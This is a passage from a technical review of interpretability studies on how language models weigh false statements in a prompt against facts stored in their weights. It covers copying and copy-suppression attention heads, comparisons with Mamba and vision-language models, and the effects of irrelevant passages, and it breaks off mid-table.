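The models predicted the stored answer more often when the false answer was closer to it in meaning. For the most similar pairs, Pythia-6.9B predicted the stored answer in almost 45% of prompts. This may be because copying a token also raises the scores of tokens with similar vectors, so a head that promotes "Google" gives "Apple" a somewhat higher score too. Ortu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they describe the models as more easily confused when the answers are alike.

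These measurements identify the heads that create the lead but, like the preference margin, can't show which answer's score changed. A head that raises the score of "Google" by 3 gets the same measurement as one that lowers the score of "Apple" by 3.

### Newer models and longer passages

Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, looked for similar heads in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They replaced short templates with NQ-Swap, a dataset that pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia passages edited to contain a false answer.

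Their method works backwards through the network from the logit of the model's answer, dividing that logit among the components that contributed to it. They scored each head by taking its average contribution to the false answer when the passage was present and subtracting its average contribution to the true answer when the model had only the question. They called the 100 heads with the highest scores "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric heads". Together these make up roughly a quarter of the heads in each model. The calculation counts only positive contributions, so it ignores any effect a head has by lowering an answer's logit.

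In Llama, removing 20 in-context heads cut performance on questions with a passage, and removing 20 parametric heads cut performance on questions without one. These drops ranged from 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and condition. Removing 100 heads of either type cut performance on the same tasks by 44% to 69%, while removing random heads made hardly any difference. The heads were identified using only NQ-Swap, but removing them hurt performance just as clearly on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

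Removing the parametric heads also made Llama slightly better at giving the passage's false answer. This suggests that stored knowledge was still competing with the passage, because removing these heads shouldn't have helped if the passage had already eliminated recall. We can't tell from this result whether the passage had weakened recall.

In-context heads include more than copying heads. Kahardipraja and colleagues found that some in-context heads, mostly in the middle layers, process the instructions in the prompt, while others in later layers copy text word for word. A model that loses the instruction-processing heads may fail because it no longer identifies what information is requested, even if it could still copy the answer.

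### When the prompt contradicts an image

Models that process images as well as text can also follow a false statement in the prompt. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used photographs in which the model could count the objects correctly when asked directly. The researchers asked the model to describe more objects than the photograph showed, such as "Describe the four waterlilies" for a picture of three. They replaced each attention head's output with an average, one head at a time, and noted which replacements restored the true count. Then they replaced the outputs of the top few heads together.

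| Model | Heads replaced | Gives the prompt's count: before | After | After replacing random heads | Gives the true count: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 10 | 42.6% | 1.4% | 37.8% | 45.7% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3 | 56.5% | 3.2% | 54.6% | 37.7% | 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 10 | 64.1% | 10.2% | 58.3% | 30.5% | 70.9% |

Replacing the heads hardly reduced counting accuracy when the prompt contained no false number, and in LLaVA-OneVision accuracy rose by about 4 percentage points. When the prompt gave the wrong colour for an object, such as a purple banana, replacing the same heads cut the share of responses that followed the prompt from 99.0% to 4.8% in LLaVA-OneVision and from 85.2% to 44.6% in Janus-Pro.

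As in the experiments on capitals, disabling the heads brought back the competing answer. But here that answer came from the image, so the result bears only indirectly on stored facts. Unexpectedly, seven of LLaVA-OneVision's top ten heads and five of Qwen2-VL's were in the first layer. A change that early affects the input to every later layer, so it is much less precise than stopping the final position from copying a number.

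Replacing the heads also increased attention to the image in all three models. In one layer of LLaVA-OneVision, the image's share of attention rose by 12 percentage points. The prompt may therefore have been drawing attention away from the image as well as supplying a number to copy. That would weaken the image-based answer at its source, much as suppression of stored knowledge would.

The strength of the competing answer also seemed to matter, as it did for common and rare countries. Models usually resisted the false number when the picture had two to four objects but followed it much more often when there were more. They were less confident about the larger counts when asked directly. For individual pictures, however, the link between confidence and following the prompt was only moderate in Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro (correlations of 0.37 and 0.46) and weak in LLaVA-OneVision (0.10).

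### Replacing attention altogether

Sadi and colleagues compared models that have attention with models that don't. Mamba is a state-space model, which reads text in order and keeps updating a fixed-size summary, and unlike a transformer, it cannot look back at an individual word. The Pythia transformers and the Mamba models were trained on the same text and divide words into the same tokens, so the researchers could match them in five pairs of similar size.

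The experiment used the 111 facts described earlier. Each false statement appeared at the beginning, middle or end of a text of 9 or 31 lines, which made six prompts per fact and 666 in all. The table shows how often each model repeated the falsehood. It omits the smallest pair of models because both often failed to pick up even a true statement from the text.

| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | All prompts, of 666 (Pythia / Mamba) | Facts both knew, 31-line texts (Pythia / Mamba) |
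|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 646 / 427 | 80 / 28 of 87 |
| 1B / 790M | 653 / 542 | 73 / 40 of 78 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 648 / 186 | 235 / 63 of 243 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 650 / 566 | 264 / 210 of 279 |

In the 2.8-billion-weight pair, Pythia repeated the falsehood and Mamba did not on 90 prompts, while the reverse happened on 6. When the Mamba models did not follow the text, they mostly gave the correct answer from their weights. The smallest Mamba model in the table was an exception, giving neither answer on 29% of the longer prompts.

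Mamba can use planted text, so its resistance to falsehoods probably doesn't come from failing to process them. Sadi and colleagues planted true statements about facts that the models had got wrong without any text. Mamba-790M gave the planted answer for all 14 of these facts, and Mamba-2.8B for 7 of 8. Greater stored knowledge doesn't fully explain the resistance either, since the last column of the table shows that the gap remains on facts stored in both models.

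The reading check is weaker than it looks, especially for the largest Mamba model, where it covers only eight facts. A model may copy a statement reliably when it has no stored answer and less reliably when it has stored a different one. Mamba's errors also depended on the position of the falsehood. In the longer texts, Mamba-2.8B repeated it 79.3% of the time when it came first, 63.1% in the middle and 86.5% at the end, while Pythia-2.8B repeated it between 93.7% and 98.2% of the time in every position. Weak copying would explain Mamba's differences by position more easily than strong recall, since the stored fact is the same wherever the falsehood appears.

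But recall seems to have mattered too. Across the four larger pairs, the Mamba models repeated only 35% of falsehoods about who wrote a book, compared with 67% of those about capitals. Sadi and colleagues suggest that names such as Austen are closely associated with their books in the training text. The differences between Mamba models are harder to explain by either mechanism, as the one with 1.4 billion weights resisted the falsehoods far more often than the one with 2.8 billion.

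The comparison between Mamba and Pythia shows that how a model combines information across a text affects whether a false statement becomes its answer. The two models also differ in other ways, so attention may not account for the whole gap. Even if it does, we can't tell from the gap whether the copied answer outweighed the recalled one or attention weakened the recall itself. Attention copies "Rome", passes information about "Rome" to the second mention of the tower, and extracts "Paris" from the tower's name, so replacing attention changes all three at once.

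Sadi and colleagues recorded only the models' answers, which can't show whether a Mamba model copies less than a transformer or keeps more of its recall. The invented scores from the worked example illustrate this. Suppose the transformer's recall is intact and "Rome" wins by 11 to 8. A Mamba model that recalls equally well but copies less, giving "Rome" only 5, would answer "Paris" by 8 to 5. Now suppose the passage has weakened the transformer's recall, and "Rome" wins by 5 to 2. A Mamba model that copies equally well but keeps its recall at full strength would also answer "Paris" by 8 to 5.

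## Attention heads that push the copied answer down

Two attention heads in GPT-2 small, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7) and L11H10 (layer 11, head 10), attend to the false answer in the prompt and lower its score. Layers and heads are numbered from 0, so layer 11 is the last of the model's 12. These negative heads help the stored answer win without raising its score, so they are easy to mistake for heads that recall facts.

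### How copy suppression works

McDougall and colleagues call what these heads do *copy suppression* and describe it in three steps. First, components in earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, such as a second "love" after "All's fair in love and". L10H7 then attends from the final position back to the first "love". Finally, it adds a vector to the residual stream that lowers the logit of "love".

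In the Eiffel Tower prompt, L10H7 would lower the score of "Rome", whether or not Rome is the right city, because the model is predicting that word and it is already in the prompt. "Paris" isn't in the prompt, so the head has no earlier occurrence to attend to and would not lower its score.

Studies of single heads often use a narrow set of artificial prompts. McDougall and colleagues instead used OpenWebText, a public imitation of the web text that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They replaced L10H7's output with its average and looked for the places where this did the most damage to the model's predictions. The worst 5% of places accounted for half of the head's total benefit. In 80% of a sample from these, all three steps were visible:

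- Just before the head, the model's ten likeliest next tokens included one already in the text.
- That token was one of the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

In one example, the head made the model less likely to follow "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" with another "Adobe" instead of "passwords".

The head's weights show the same pattern across most of the vocabulary. In a simplified calculation where each position holds information about only one token, 84.7% of tokens were among the ten whose scores fell most when the head attended to them. For 95.7% of tokens, when the model was predicting the token, the head attended most strongly to that same token.

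To find out how much of the head's work this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does. They kept only the part of its output that lowers the token it attends to, and only for the 5% of tokens in the text that the model was predicting most strongly. They then compared this stripped-down head with having no head at all:

effect explained = 1 − D(stripped-down head) / D(head's direct effect replaced by its average)

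D is the average KL divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are) from the model's normal output. The result was 76.9%, so copy suppression accounts for most but not all of what L10H7 does on ordinary text.

It is less clear why training produces such heads. Most heads in GPT-2 small make the model more overconfident, while L10H7 makes it less so. L10H7 may therefore stop the model from relying too heavily on repeated words, although McDougall and colleagues call this speculative. They also found signs of copy suppression in larger models, up to a Pythia model with about 6 billion weights, but did not work out the mechanism there.

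### Self-repair

Copy suppression weakens when an experimenter removes the copying, because there is less to suppress. This is one form of *self-repair*, in which later components compensate for an ablated one.

McDougall and colleagues measured self-repair on sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave milk to", where the answer is "John". In GPT-2 small, three heads in layer 9 do most of the work of copying "John" to the output. L10H7 and L11H10 then lower its score, though not by enough to change the answer. After the researchers ablated the three copying heads, the two negative heads lowered "John" by less. For each later component c, they calculated its share of the total repair:

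share of c = (contribution of c after − contribution of c before) / (sum of the same difference over all later components)

A component's contribution is the amount it adds directly to the lead of "John" over "Mary". The two negative heads together supplied 39% of the repair. Other heads, called backup heads, helped by starting to copy "John". The negative heads also compensate for each other. If L10H7 is missing, the copied token is still strongly predicted at L11H10, which then lowers that prediction more.

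The 39% comes from one task in one small model, and even there McDougall and colleagues could attribute only part of the heads' response to the prediction of "John" itself. But the basic effect would also apply to the Eiffel Tower prompt, so ablating heads on that prompt could understate how much they copied.

### How the stored answer gains

Ortu and colleagues found that the same two heads reduced the lead of the context answer ("Google") over the stored one ("Apple") in their "Redefine" prompts. L10H7 supplied 33% of all the contributions that reduced this lead, and L11H10 supplied 37%.

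Both heads attended mainly to "Google" rather than to the iPhone's name. On average, L10H7 lowered the context answer's logit by 1.13 and L11H10 lowered it by 1.05, more than any other heads in the model. They added less to the stored answer's logit than the average for their layers. The logit for "Apple" therefore rose relative to the logit for "Google" mainly because these heads lowered the latter.

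Recall may have supplied more than the remaining 30% of the score for "Apple", because a head that raises the scores of all technology company names equally could add a lot to "Apple" without changing the gap between the two answers.

Ablating both heads cut the share of stored answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Ortu and colleagues then strengthened the heads by multiplying each one's attention weight from the final position to the false answer by 5, after also trying 2, 10 and 100. This changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention weights but raised the share of stored answers from 4% to about 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to about 50%. By contrast, when Yu and colleagues turned up their memory head, which favours the stored capital, the share of stored answers hardly rose. The models and prompts differed, but lowering the rival answer seems to work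 better than raising the stored one.

Negative heads reduce context support (C) without changing recall strength (R). They therefore help explain how a model can still answer from stored knowledge when the prompt contradicts it, but they are not evidence that the prompt suppresses that knowledge.

Strengthening these heads can still provide evidence about recall, because it removes the false answer's lead and shows which answer the model would give instead. The table continues the invented example. Copying adds 13 to "Rome" under override and 7 under suppression of stored knowledge.

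| | Override | Suppression of stored knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, with negative heads as usual | 13 − 2 = 11 | 7 − 2 = 5 |
| Rome, with negative heads five times as strong | 13 − 10 = 3 | 7 − 10 = −3 |
| Paris | 8 | 2 |
| London | 3 | 3 |
| Answer after strengthening | Paris | London |

On this reasoning, the switch to the stored answer in about half of the prompts suggests that recall was often still strong enough for that answer to outscore every other candidate. This inference holds only if the model recalled those answers.

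### Where the rescued answers came from

Three replications of this work appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025: *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues), *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues), and *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues). They share a co-author, Maria Heuss, so they are not fully independent.

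All three confirmed the main pattern in GPT-2 small, where a few attention heads in the later layers largely determine which answer the model gives. The first two also confirmed it in Pythia-6.9B. On the original 10,000 prompts for GPT-2 small, Campregher and colleagues counted 412 stored answers with the weights unchanged and 5,032 after multiplying the two attention weights by 5. Multiplying by 10 gave slightly more, 5,274. Setting the weights to zero left only 65, which matches the 0.65% that Ortu and colleagues reported. Multiplying the weights of random heads in the same layers by up to 10 made little difference, so the effect depends on these particular heads.

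In 62.3% of the prompts for GPT-2 small, the subject's name contained the true answer. Dotsinski and colleagues give examples such as "Nintendo DS Lite" and "Honda Aviator", where the model can find the manufacturer by copying part of the product's name. Campregher and colleagues therefore analysed prompts with and without this hint separately. With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 71% of the prompts with the hint but only 23% of those without it. In 45% of the prompts without the hint, it gave neither the true answer nor the false one.

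GPT-2 small may never have stored many of the facts it was tested on. Ortu and colleagues meant to use only facts that each model could complete correctly, but Dotsinski and colleagues found that the true answer was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts. Pushing down the false answer can't produce a true answer that the model never stored, which may explain some of the 45%.

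Pythia-6.9B gives better evidence about stored knowledge. It passed the same check on 9,137 of its 10,000 facts, and only 2,855 of its prompts contained a hint. In prompts without a hint, strengthening the three heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. So the intervention seems to recover some stored answers, but far fewer than the overall figures for GPT-2 small suggest.

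### Do the heads penalise falsehoods or all copying?

The heads might help the stored answer by lowering the scores of only those tokens that conflict with the model's stored knowledge, or by lowering the score of any token the model is about to copy. Either mechanism would lower the false answer's score when the prompt contains a false statement.

Campregher and colleagues tested the two possibilities with prompts containing a true statement, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Strengthening the heads should make the model give the true answer less often if they suppress copying in general, but should do little harm if they suppress only falsehoods.

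The models gave the true answer less often as the multiplier rose. In GPT-2 small, the share of true answers fell below 90% at a multiplier of 5 and below 70% at 10. In Pythia-6.9B, it also fell below 70% at 10, and most of the other responses were words such as "the" or "also". This is good evidence that the heads suppress copying in general, and it fits the earlier finding that L10H7 lowers the score of almost any token it attends to.

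The loss was smaller than that of false answers in the original prompts, but general copy suppression predicts this too. When the statement is true, recall and copying support the same word. In the invented example, "Paris" would get 8 from recall and 13 from copying. Even if the negative heads subtracted 10, "Paris" would still have 11, compared with 3 for "London".

Wiegman and colleagues concluded instead that the heads are "copy regulators", which penalise copying false information and reward copying true information. This is hard to reconcile with the test on true statements, where strengthening the heads made true answers less common. Wiegman and colleagues also found that strengthening several of these heads together had more effect than their separate results would suggest, and that turning down the copying heads at the same time helped further. General copy suppression can explain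 both results, since each change reduces support for the false answer.

If the heads can't distinguish true statements from false ones, they favor stored knowledge only as a side effect of suppressing copied answers. When the prompt is right and the stored answer is wrong, they would make the model more likely to give the wrong answer.

### Other subjects and a newer model

Dotsinski and colleagues sorted the prompts for GPT-2 small by subject. More than half were about vehicles or about computers and electronics, the subjects where product names tend to contain the maker's name. After they strengthened L10H7 and L11H10 (which they call "ablation", although it makes the heads stronger), true answers outnumbered false ones only in those two categories and in "Internet and Telecom". On MQuAKE, a dataset with more questions about entertainment, sport and government, the intervention had little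 effect in most categories, but this result is tentative because only 228 prompts were usable.

Campregher and colleagues found that the type of answer mattered more than the type of subject. In GPT-2 small, the main heads varied in strength across answer types, but each consistently favoured either the true answer or the false one. In Pythia-6.9B, which answer some heads favoured depended on the type. For example, head 5 in layer 24 favoured the false answer when the answer was a place and the true one when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it.

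The intervention also did little in Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false answer. Switching it off and strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Many more heads may contribute in this model, or the logit lens may have missed the important ones. All of these experiments used base models, which have had no further training to follow instructions, so they don't show how a chatbot would behave.

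### Changing the wording

The original prompts repeat the same wording in two sentences. Campregher and colleagues reworded one or both sentences and tested GPT-2 small on the results. For example, "iPhone was developed by" became "Consider iPhone. It was developed by" or "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by". The table shows how many of the 10,000 prompts the model completed with the true answer.

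| False statement | Sentence to complete | No change | Multiplied by 5 | Multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 |
| Consider | Plain | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 |
| Plain | Consider | 603 | 6,175 | 3,924 |
| Consider | Consider | 45 | 2,896 | 4,481 |
| Many people know | Many people know | 10 | 2,990 | 3,297 |

True answers were rarest when the two sentences had the same form, as expected if induction heads do the copying. Strengthening the negative heads helped with every wording, but a multiplier of 10 worked better than 5 only when the forms matched, perhaps because stronger copying needs a larger penalty to cancel it.

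The results also depended on the first word of the prompt. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other words and counted the prompts in which GPT-2 small gave either the true answer or the false one. Strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from 1.9% to 30.8% with "Review" and from 6.3% to 50.2% with "Validate".

Turning the second sentence into a question made a much bigger difference. With prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. What company developed iPhone? Answer:", GPT-2 small gave the true answer in 2,158 of 4,329 cases before any intervention. Rewording the prompt worked about as well as strengthening the heads did on the original prompts.

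Strengthening the heads as well left only 175 false answers across the 4,329 prompts. The model gave the true answer on 2,751 prompts (64%) and some third answer on 1,403 (32%). Dotsinski and colleagues report a 94% share of true answers, but that figure leaves out the third answers.

GPT-2 small had answered all of these questions correctly when the prompt contained no false statement, so the third answers could be a sign that the false statement weakened recall, as with "London" in the invented example. But the intervention itself may have caused them. A head that strongly lowers the score of "Google" may also lower the scores of similar names, including "Apple", and a large change to attention can disrupt the model in other ways. We would need to measure recall directly to distinguish these explanations.

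## Context that reduces the recall of the stored fact

Switching off copying heads can restore a stored answer, but it doesn't show whether the false passage had also weakened recall. Paraselli and colleagues tested this by comparing questions that name a famous person, building or artwork with questions that show a picture instead. Models were usually more likely to keep their stored answer when given the picture, probably because a false passage weakens recall from a name much more than recall from a picture.

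### Names and pictures

The study tested seven vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Paraselli and colleagues built 37,970 test pairs, each with an entity and a short passage containing one false fact about it. Of these, 2,856 are about celebrities (occupation, birth year or nationality), 16,230 are about buildings (country, completion year or architect) and 18,884 are about artworks (artist or current location).

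Every prompt contains the passage, the entity and the question, in that order. The passage is always text that names the entity. Only the entity after the passage changes form, and it is either a written name or a picture. The model is instructed to use both the passage and its own knowledge, so an answer from either source follows the instructions.

For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs where it could identify the picture and answer the question correctly from both the name and the picture when no passage contradicted the answer. This removed most of the data. Gemma-3-12B started with 5,410 pairs about a building's country. It identified the picture in 256 of them and also answered correctly in 224. Across all question types, 1,528 pairs remained for this model, or 4%. The remaining entities are probably very famous, so the results apply to facts that the models have learned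 well.

On those 224 pairs, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored country for 5 (2.23%) when the question named the building and 186 (83.04%) when it showed a picture. The table gives the share of stored answers for the three question types with the largest gaps.

| Model | Occupation (name / picture) | Building's country (name / picture) | Artist (name / picture) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.7% / 24.6% | 2.2% / 83.0% | 5.6% / 37.4% |
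| Gemma-3-27B | 11.6% / 13.2% | 3.6% / 2.9% | 13.1% / 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.6% / 60.7% | 21.8% / 34.8% | 4.0% / 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.4% / 21.6% | 35.2% / 55.5% | 14.5% / 24.5% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 48.9% / 77.2% | 88.8% / 98.9% | 25.9% / 74.5% |

The gap of 81 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B is by far the largest. Gemma-3-27B has hardly any gap, and for artists its gap is reversed. Size alone doesn't explain this, because the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B still kept more stored answers with pictures. Some question types show no gap even in the smaller models. For example, Gemma-3-12B gave the stored birth year 2.94% of the time with either form.

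### Tracing the difference to the MLPs

The main causal tests used the smallest model from each family (Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Ministral-3-8B) and the three question types in the table. Most of these tests measured the preference margin, which rises when the model favours the stored answer more.

The first test removed the MLP outputs at the entity's tokens, five neighbouring layers at a time. When the question used a picture, this moved the models strongly towards the passage's answer, with the largest effect in the early layers of Gemma and Qwen and around layers 9 to 14 in Ministral. When the question used a name, the same removal changed the margin much less. So these MLPs support the stored answer for pictures but seem to do little for names once a false passage is present.

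Both of the study's explanations fit this result: recall from names may be weak to begin with, or the passage may weaken it.

To choose between these explanations, Paraselli and colleagues stopped the entity's tokens from attending to the passage, first in the first layer alone and then in one more layer at a time. Later tokens in the prompt could still attend to the passage, so the model could still copy the false answer from it. The mask moved all three models strongly towards the stored answer when the entity was named, but had only a small effect when it was shown in a picture.

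To check for indirect copying through the name's vector, the researchers applied the mask again but kept the MLP outputs at the entity's tokens fixed at their values from the unmasked run. Most of the shift towards the stored answer disappeared, so the mask worked mainly by changing those outputs and much less through attention directly.

Together, the tests suggest that recall from names is not weak to begin with. If it were, blocking attention from the name to the passage shouldn't have made the MLPs contribute so much more to the stored answer. Paraselli and colleagues conclude that early attention to the passage reduces MLP recall for names, which this report calls suppression of stored knowledge.

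Gemma-3-27B follows the passage about equally often for names and pictures, so if suppression causes the gap in other models, it should affect both forms in this one, and it did. Removing the MLPs had a much smaller effect for either form than it had for pictures in the smaller models, and masking attention to the passage moved the model towards the stored answer for both.

The results for birth years are less clear. Removing the MLPs didn't move the models towards the passage's answer for either names or pictures. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that models may store birth years differently, or hardly at all. But the passage might also have suppressed recall for both names and pictures, as in Gemma-3-27B. They report no masking test for birth years that could distinguish between these explanations.

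A passage can apparently also weaken recall without changing the answer. Ministral-3-8B still answered with the stored country for 88.8% of named buildings, yet its masking results followed nearly the same pattern across all three question types.

### Why pictures escape

A model links a written name to its entity almost immediately, but it needs more processing to connect a picture with stored knowledge. By the time the model has identified the Eiffel Tower in a picture, it may already be past the layers in which a passage could weaken recall.

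Paraselli and colleagues tested this by *back-patching*. They ran each model without the false passage, saved the picture's vectors from a layer in the second half of the network, and pasted them into the first layer of a run with the passage, so that the model started with a picture it had already identified. The share of stored answers fell, and for the later source layers it approached the share for names. Gemma reached that level earliest, while Ministral changed little until the later layers. Third answers stayed near zero until the last layer in Gemma and Qwen but began to rise around layer 30 in Ministral, so Ministral's results for the final layers are less reliable.

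Back-patching supports the idea that timing matters, but it's weaker evidence of suppression. When a picture's vectors resemble those of a name, attention heads can also match the picture more easily with the name in the passage, which would help them copy the false answer.

The same ambiguity affects another experiment, in which the passage itself showed a picture of an entity and said that the entity was in some other country. When the question then named the entity, all three models gave more stored answers than before. When the question repeated the picture, they gave fewer, and the drop was smaller if it used a different picture of the same entity. Suppression that depends on a close match between passage and question would produce this pattern, but so would copying, since induction heads work best when something in the prompt repeats exactly.

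The MLP test is more informative here. Removing the MLPs at the name in the question had little effect on Gemma and Qwen when the passage also used the name, but moved them strongly towards the passage's answer when the passage used a picture instead. The MLPs at the name therefore contributed more to recalling the stored fact when the passage used a picture. In Ministral, removing the MLPs moved the model towards the passage's answer for both names and pictures, so the passage hadn't fully suppressed recall for either.

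### What the margin leaves open

The preference margin can't show which answer's score changed. Paraselli and colleagues infer that the passage makes the MLPs promote the stored answer less, but the MLPs might instead promote the passage's answer more. For example, attention could bring "Rome" into the name's vector, and the MLPs could then strengthen it. The MLPs would then be relaying a copied answer, and recall of "Paris" could stay intact.

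The invented scores from the worked example show how similar suppression and relayed copying can look. Suppose the name's MLPs normally add 6 to "Paris". Under suppression, the passage reduces this to 0. Under relayed copying, the MLPs still add 6 to "Paris" but also add 6 to "Rome".

| Test | Suppression: Paris / Rome | Relayed copying: Paris / Rome | Margin in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conflict prompt | 2 / 5 | 8 / 11 | −3 |
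| Remove the name's MLP outputs | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 | −3 |
| Stop the name from reading the passage | 8 / 5 | 8 / 5 | +3 |
| Do the same, but hold the MLP outputs at their conflict values | 2 / 5 | 8 / 11 | −3 |

All four margins are the same, although recall has failed in one case and is intact in the other. Pasting in the name's MLP outputs from a run on the question alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases either. It would give 8 for "Paris" and 5 for "Rome" in both, because it both restores any lost recall and removes any relayed copying.

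The appendices don't resolve this, because they don't show how the probability of each answer changed separately. They do check that the interventions didn't simply push the models towards a third answer. In the masking tests, third answers stayed below 10%. They rose more in Ministral when the researchers removed MLPs, but excluding those responses didn't change the trend. Measuring recall strength (R) in the conflict prompt would distinguish suppression, where R would be −1, from relayed copying, where it would be 5.

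There is weak evidence of relaying. When the researchers removed only a few layers of MLPs at a time, Gemma moved slightly towards the stored answer for pictures. They suggest that some small groups of MLPs may promote the passage's answer.

Suppression is still the simpler explanation. Relayed copying could explain everything only if the MLPs' support for the two answers nearly cancelled out in all three models, since otherwise removing the MLPs would have changed the margin more. Both could well be happening, with the passage weakening recall somewhat and the MLPs passing on some of the false answer.

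It is also unclear whether the contradiction itself causes the loss of recall. Paraselli and colleagues describe attention as detecting a conflict, but their mask hides the whole passage, including its true statements. They didn't repeat the test with a passage that matched the stored fact or one about an unrelated subject.

The results also come from vision-language models, and the causal tests used models with 7 to 27 billion weights. The prompts with names contain no images, so text-only models may well behave the same way, but the study doesn't test them. *From RAGs to rich parameters* reported similar losses in two text-only models, Phi-2 and Llama-2 7B, but it corrupted the prompts unequally, so both results are weak evidence.

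### Passages with no answer to copy

An irrelevant passage seems like a good way to isolate suppression of the stored fact, because it contains no competing answer for the model to copy. Jeripity Venkata's example uses a passage on medieval poetry, which names no rival film director.

His figure of over 60% for such losses goes beyond its source. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* gives the figure as an example from scientific knowledge, and applies it to the use of context in general, not to irrelevant passages.

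The paper tests irrelevant passages separately, but they are more closely related to the questions than poetry is. When the question was who wrote *The Program*, the context described two other authors, and the model had to choose between the right author, a wrong one and "unknown". The researchers had already checked that each model had stored the relevant facts. The table shows how often models chose "unknown" on factual questions under three instructions.

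| Model | Combine the text with your own knowledge | The text is not sufficient, so use your own knowledge | State your own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 6.1% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 50.4% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.1% | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.4% | 23.9% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2 7B | 80.6% | 41.8% | 4.6% |

Under the first instruction, most models answered "unknown" to at least half of the questions, even though they were told to use their own knowledge. Under the last instruction, with the passages still in the prompt, "unknown" almost disappeared and most models reached about 80% accuracy. So most models could still recall most of the facts with the passages present, and they may have answered "unknown" earlier because they treated the passages as the only acceptable source.

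Some of the models' written reasoning supports this. The researchers read 200 failures by Llama 3.1 70B on scientific questions where the passage gave only part of the information needed. In 93.5% of them, the model relied on the passage and the answer options, and wrote that it had too little information. The researchers suspect instruction training is the cause, because it teaches models to answer from either a text or memory, but seldom from both. All of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and o1, which reasons at length before answering, already had much less trouble than the others.

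An instruction can have the same effect without a passage. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) tested six models on 125 questions about facts from Wikidata, an online database. He scored answers from 0 to 1 by how closely their words matched the correct answer. The models scored 0.299 when the prompt supplied no facts and let them use their own knowledge, but 0.035 when it supplied no facts and instructed them to answer only from the provided facts. Researchers who add both a passage and an instruction to rely on it could easily attribute the instruction's effect to the passage. Canedo made this mistake in an earlier version of his results and withdrew the finding.

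He also gave the models facts that belonged to a different question. When allowed to use their own knowledge, they scored 0.231 on average, compared with 0.299 when they had no facts. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-5 rose from 0.334 to 0.387 and GPT-5 Mini from 0.282 to 0.356, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell to 0.027 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also lost nearly all of its score.

These figures don't isolate suppression, because the two conditions used different prompts. One asked the models to answer as well as they could from their own knowledge, and the other told them to combine that knowledge with the information provided. This difference could account for some or all of the average loss. It less easily explains why some models improved and others got worse, since every model received the same two prompts. Irrelevant facts therefore don't seem to reduce the use of stored knowledge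 in every model.

These behavioural results don't show whether a model failed to recall an answer or recalled it and left it out. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) examines a model's internal states and finds that the wording of a request can stop recall. A model that had learned facts as statements answered correctly 99.7% of the time when requests were also phrased as statements. Replacing one of its internal states with the state produced by a request phrased as a list, without changing the original request, reduced accuracy to 2.3%. The reverse replacement raised accuracy on the list requests from 0% to 96.3%.

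Replacing the state at the entity's own token had no effect on the list requests, so the state that mattered was elsewhere. This result fits a failure at extraction, where the model still has the fact but doesn't retrieve it. The experiment changed the form of the request and included no passage, so it shows only that something other than a rival answer can block recall. A passage might block recall in a similar way.

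### Unrelated text can create a rival

Even an unrelated statement can change a model's answer. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put such statements before factual questions. Asked for the original language of the film *A Secret*, Llama 3 8B answered "French". When the question followed the statement "Honda Civic, produced by Honda", the model answered "Japanese", a word that does not appear in the prompt. It seems to have taken the type of answer, a language, from the question and the link to Japan from the statement about Honda.

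One experiment paired about 27,600 questions with 3,900 unrelated statements each, for roughly 106 million prompts. Adding a statement changed 38.3% of Llama's answers and 48.0% of Mistral 7B's. Accuracy fell much less, from 47.2% to 43.1% for Llama and from 38.2% to 35.3% for Mistral. Both models answered more than half of the questions wrong without the statements, so many of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another. A high rate of changed answers is therefore poor evidence that a model failed to recall facts it had stored.

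Cheng and colleagues also examined 500 likely answers that appeared only after the unrelated statement. Of these, 71.0% were of the right kind and drew on something identifiable in the statement. This undermines the idea that irrelevant passages rule out override, because the model can build a competing answer from them.

Patching revealed two routes through Llama, one carrying information from the question and the other from the unrelated statement. Both were active whichever answer the model gave. To compare their strength, Cheng and colleagues added noise to the relevant words, restored internal states one at a time, and measured how much each restoration favoured one answer over the other.

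| Which answer won | Largest effect, question route | Largest effect, statement route |
|---|---|---|
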